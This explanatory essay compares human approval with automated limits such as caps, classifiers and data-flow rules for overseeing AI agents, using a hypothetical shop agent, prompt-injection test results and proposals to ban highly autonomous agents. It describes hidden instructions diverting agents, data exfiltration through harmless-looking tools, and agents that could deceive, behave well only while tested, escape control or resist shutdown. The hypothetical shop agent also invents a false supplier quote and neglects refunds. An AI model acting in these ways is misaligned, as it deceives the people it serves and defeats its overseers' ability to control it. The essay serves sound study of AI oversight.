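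Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which the agent follows a project's instructions to fetch files with a harmless-looking tool that steals data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

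The trial also doesn't exactly compare consent with measurement. A classifier sets no cap, and its makers can't prove that it will block a given kind of action. It also partly enforces the user's consent, because it checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. The trial is good evidence that an automated judge catches dangerous commands more often than a person clicking through prompts, but it provides no evidence that a spending limit would have caught them, or that a classifier would block a shop agent from canceling the advertising.

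Anthropic doesn't rely on the classifier alone. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A formal rule for when to ask

Kolluri and colleagues require an agent to ask before any consequential action that untrusted text has influenced. They use this fixed rule instead of a classifier, which may be wrong.

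The agent can avoid some requests by not reading untrusted text. If a customer emails the shop, the agent can store the message unread in a sealed variable and have a second, isolated model extract the order number.

The rule has an exception for sending information. Every piece of data carries a list of people who may read it, and anything the agent makes from two sources inherits only the readers they share:

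$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

If the owner, the accountant and the advertising agency may read the sales report, but only the owner and the accountant may read a supplier's contract, then only those two may read a summary of both. The agent may send that summary to the accountant without asking, even after opening an untrusted email, but it needs approval to send it to the agency.

Earlier systems enforced such rules without telling the agent about them, so it often ran into them by accident. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can see the rules and the labels. Before it opens untrusted text, it has to justify doing so and list the actions it means to take afterwards. They compared it with three other designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. These are the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI model:

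| Design | Human interventions on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with the data-flow rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier system that can also hide untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was much larger with o4-mini. Interventions fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of completed tasks fell slightly, from 75.7 to 73.2 per cent. The benefit of telling an agent the rules therefore depends a good deal on the model. The example in which one endorsement of an email replaces ten approvals illustrates how Prudentia can save effort, but it is not a measured result.

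In a second set of tests, agents commented or voted on posts in simulated websites that contained hidden instructions. The instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. These tasks suited Prudentia because an agent can vote on a post without reading it.

This is probably the best evidence that a formal limit can reduce the number of approval requests without weakening protection. But the protection covers only attacks that arrive through outside data. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't replace a person in catching an agent's own errors, such as misreading an instruction. The rule also wouldn't stop the shop agent from inventing a competitor's quote. If the agent emails the supplier because the owner told it to raise profit, no untrusted text has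 influenced the decision, so the false email goes out without an approval request.

### The shop under four arrangements

Suppose the shop agent takes 2,000 actions a month. The owner could approve every action, approve a plan at the start of each month, or set caps of 50 actions in a row and £500 of spending a week and leave the agent alone. Alternatively, the agent could ask the owner whenever it reaches a cap. The owner would then add three more triggers for asking: a payment to a new supplier, a cancellation, and a refund request unanswered for three days.

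| | Approve every action | Approve a monthly plan | Caps alone | Caps that trigger approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores 60 refund requests | Misses it, because the agent proposes nothing | Misses it unless the plan covers refunds | Misses it | Alerts the owner after three days |
| It invents a competitor's quote | Stops it only if the owner knows the quote is false | Misses it if the plan just promises to negotiate | Misses it | Misses it |
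| It cancels the advertising | Stops it if the owner foresees the lost customers | Stops it if the plan mentions it and the owner foresees the loss | Misses it, because cancelling costs nothing | Asks, and then depends on the owner |
| It pays £5,000 in advance to a fraudulent supplier | Stops it if the owner checks the supplier | Misses it if the plan only allows for new stock | Stops it | Asks, and then depends on the owner |
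| It gets stuck in an expensive loop | Stops it once the owner notices the repetition | Misses it until the next review | Stops it at the cap | Asks at the cap |
| New problems it causes | Hours of clicking, delays and careless approvals | Steps that no longer make sense when prices change | Delays to refunds the shop owes | Interruptions at awkward times, and approvals that lift a useful cap |

Requiring approval protects the owner from harmful actions the agent proposes, but not from neglected duties, because neglect involves no proposal to review. Counting overdue refunds can reveal this neglect, but only if the owner thinks to do it.

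The false quote gets past nearly every limit, since a single email is too small to exceed any cap and the owner would have to know the competitor's real prices to object. Requiring approval for every email to a supplier would at least show the quote to the owner. An independent check of the facts in each email would help more.

Letting the owner approve payments that exceed the caps helps when the caps would otherwise block something good. Under caps alone, some customers wait weeks for their refunds, but with this option the owner can approve all 60 payments that afternoon. It also weakens the protection against fraud. A hard cap would have blocked the £5,000 payment whatever the owner thought of it, whereas an owner who can approve it and clicks "yes" without checking the supplier loses the money.

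The arrangements also differ in how much of the owner's time they take. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people took 33 seconds per approval on the best approval screen. At that rate, 2,000 approvals a month would take more than 18 hours. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at the vehicle company Nuro that is closer to the last arrangement. A small model approved routine actions, about 90 per cent of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. If the shop's triggers also sent a tenth of actions to the owner, reviewing them would take just under two hours a month.

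Fewer requests could also mean better decisions. Let $r$ be the share of harmful actions that lead to a request, and $d$ the share of those requests that the owner refuses. Then

$$\text{share of harmful actions stopped} = r \times d.$$

If the owner must approve every action, $r = 1$, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts in a session, so $d$ might be 0.05. With triggers, the owner sees about ten requests per working day, and $d$ might stay near the 0.17 that testers managed early on. The triggers would then stop more harm than universal approval as long as $r$ is above $0.05/0.17 \approx 0.29$, which means they could miss 70 per cent of the harmful actions.

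That is a low bar, but 17 per cent is also a poor refusal rate. If half of the harmful actions reach the owner, who refuses 17 per cent of them, the triggers stop fewer than one in ten. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best screen refused about 76 per cent of unsafe requests. At that rate the same triggers would stop 38 per cent of harmful actions, though a real owner would probably do worse because they see fewer unsafe requests. The calculation suggests that an owner should cut the number of requests and improve the information in each one. It also treats every harmful action as equally serious, although emptying a shop's bank account would hurt the business more than sending a rude email.

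### The case for consent

A cap on steps or spending guards only against harms that somebody thought to measure. The owner knows other things that may never have been written down, such as that a certain supplier once rescued the shop at Christmas, or that regular customers hate sudden price rises. If the agent has to ask for consent before dropping that supplier, the owner can object.

Consent also keeps a particular person answerable. A spending cap sets a limit, but an agent can stay under £500 a week without anyone learning where the money went. Surapani and colleagues also want the answerable person to be able to see what the agent did and intervene while it works.

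The strongest evidence against consent concerns only one form of it, frequent prompts to approve small commands. People rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they take larger decisions more seriously. But people who checked a browser agent's work often accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible, so serious attention may not be enough.

### The case for measurement

Software applies a limit to the ten-thousandth action in the same way as to the first, which people can't do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login and access standards, warns that users will face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread. South expects many users to approve them by reflex.

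A limit enforced outside the model still applies when the agent oversteps without asking. An outsider can inspect such a limit before the agent starts work, but it is hard at any time to check how carefully an owner is paying attention.

The weakness is that the permission behind a cap has to cover work nobody has planned yet. South notes that authorising flexible agents in advance conflicts with the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The shop agent might need to email any supplier at some point in the six months, so the owner grants access to all of them on the first day. The agent can then send the false quote even in a month when it has no reason to contact anyone.

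Measurement therefore works better against harms that are visible in the action itself, such as a large payment, a deletion or a file going to the wrong person. A person is more likely to notice harm that depends on the agent's reasons or on what it left out, provided they are asked and given the relevant facts. Most experiments so far concern harms visible in the action. For example, nobody in Anthropic's trial had to judge whether six months of reasonable-looking decisions were ruining a business.

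### Should some agents never be built?

Both kinds of limit assume that the person or software restraining the agent can keep doing so. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) doubt that this will hold for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. An agent that maximises its reward over a long period has a reason to take humans out of the loop, since they might withhold the reward, and to deceive people and resist their control if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

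The argument depends on a problem with testing, described in CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it an opportunity to do so. If the opportunity is real, the agent may escape, which is the disaster the test was meant to prevent. If it is fake, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well. This second outcome is plausible because models have already noticed that they were in simulated shops.

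If Cohen and colleagues are right, a good record is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because an agent waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same record. Yet Osogami's autonomy limit rises as shorter sequences of actions prove safe, and an owner would naturally relax approvals after a year without trouble.

The proposal leaves open the hard questions of where "sufficiently capable" begins and who decides. It also means losing any good such agents might do. The shop agent would almost certainly be permitted today, because it plans badly over six months and has no realistic way to escape its owner. Its successors may be harder to classify, since developers are trying to build agents that can handle longer tasks.

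*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that risk to people grows with each transfer of control to the model, and that errors that stay small in a simple system can compound in one that takes many steps.

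They reached this view by reviewing research, product descriptions and news reports and sorting the benefits and risks by the values at stake. They ran no experiment that varied an agent's autonomy and measured the harm. They also find that an agent that needs less guidance can be more useful, for example to a blind person navigating a busy staircase. They recommend keeping some human control, in "semi-autonomous" systems, and avoiding only the highest level of autonomy.

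It isn't entirely clear where that level starts. Their ranking defines a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and executes new code, which would include Claude Code and many other products. Their argument adds that the agent can do so "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude a coding agent in a well-sealed container. The second definition is more practical, but it makes the ban depend on how good the constraints are.

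The two proposals would also forbid different agents. Cohen and colleagues would worry about a highly capable long-term planner even if it could use only ten fixed tools, while Mitchell and colleagues would worry about an agent with unrestricted use of a computer even if it were unskilled.

### What current rules require

Existing rules rarely favor either consent or measurement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and would probably not apply to an agent that sets prices in a small shop. Under the article, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each action beforehand, so an agent that runs under caps could comply if a person can stop it.

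The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, has also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Singapore's governance framework for agents comes closest to caps that trigger approval. It calls on organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve, and gives four reasons for setting a checkpoint: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Guidance from an international meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore in May 2026 adds that developers should require more approvals at first and fewer as an agent proves reliable, instead of fixing its level of autonomy in advance.

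For the shop, that might mean raising the spending cap from £500 to £750 after three good months. This is a sensible way to handle ordinary unreliability, which a record reveals. It protects less against the agent that Cohen and colleagues fear, and even an honest agent's record may mislead if the owner was approving payments without reading them.

Companies are also writing rules for the models themselves. In September 2026, Microsoft AI drafted a *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the models it builds. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that it also ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail rather than work around a rule. If a shop agent following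 this code reached its spending cap with the refunds half paid, it would stop and tell the owner, while an agent without such a rule might look for another account to pay from. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.
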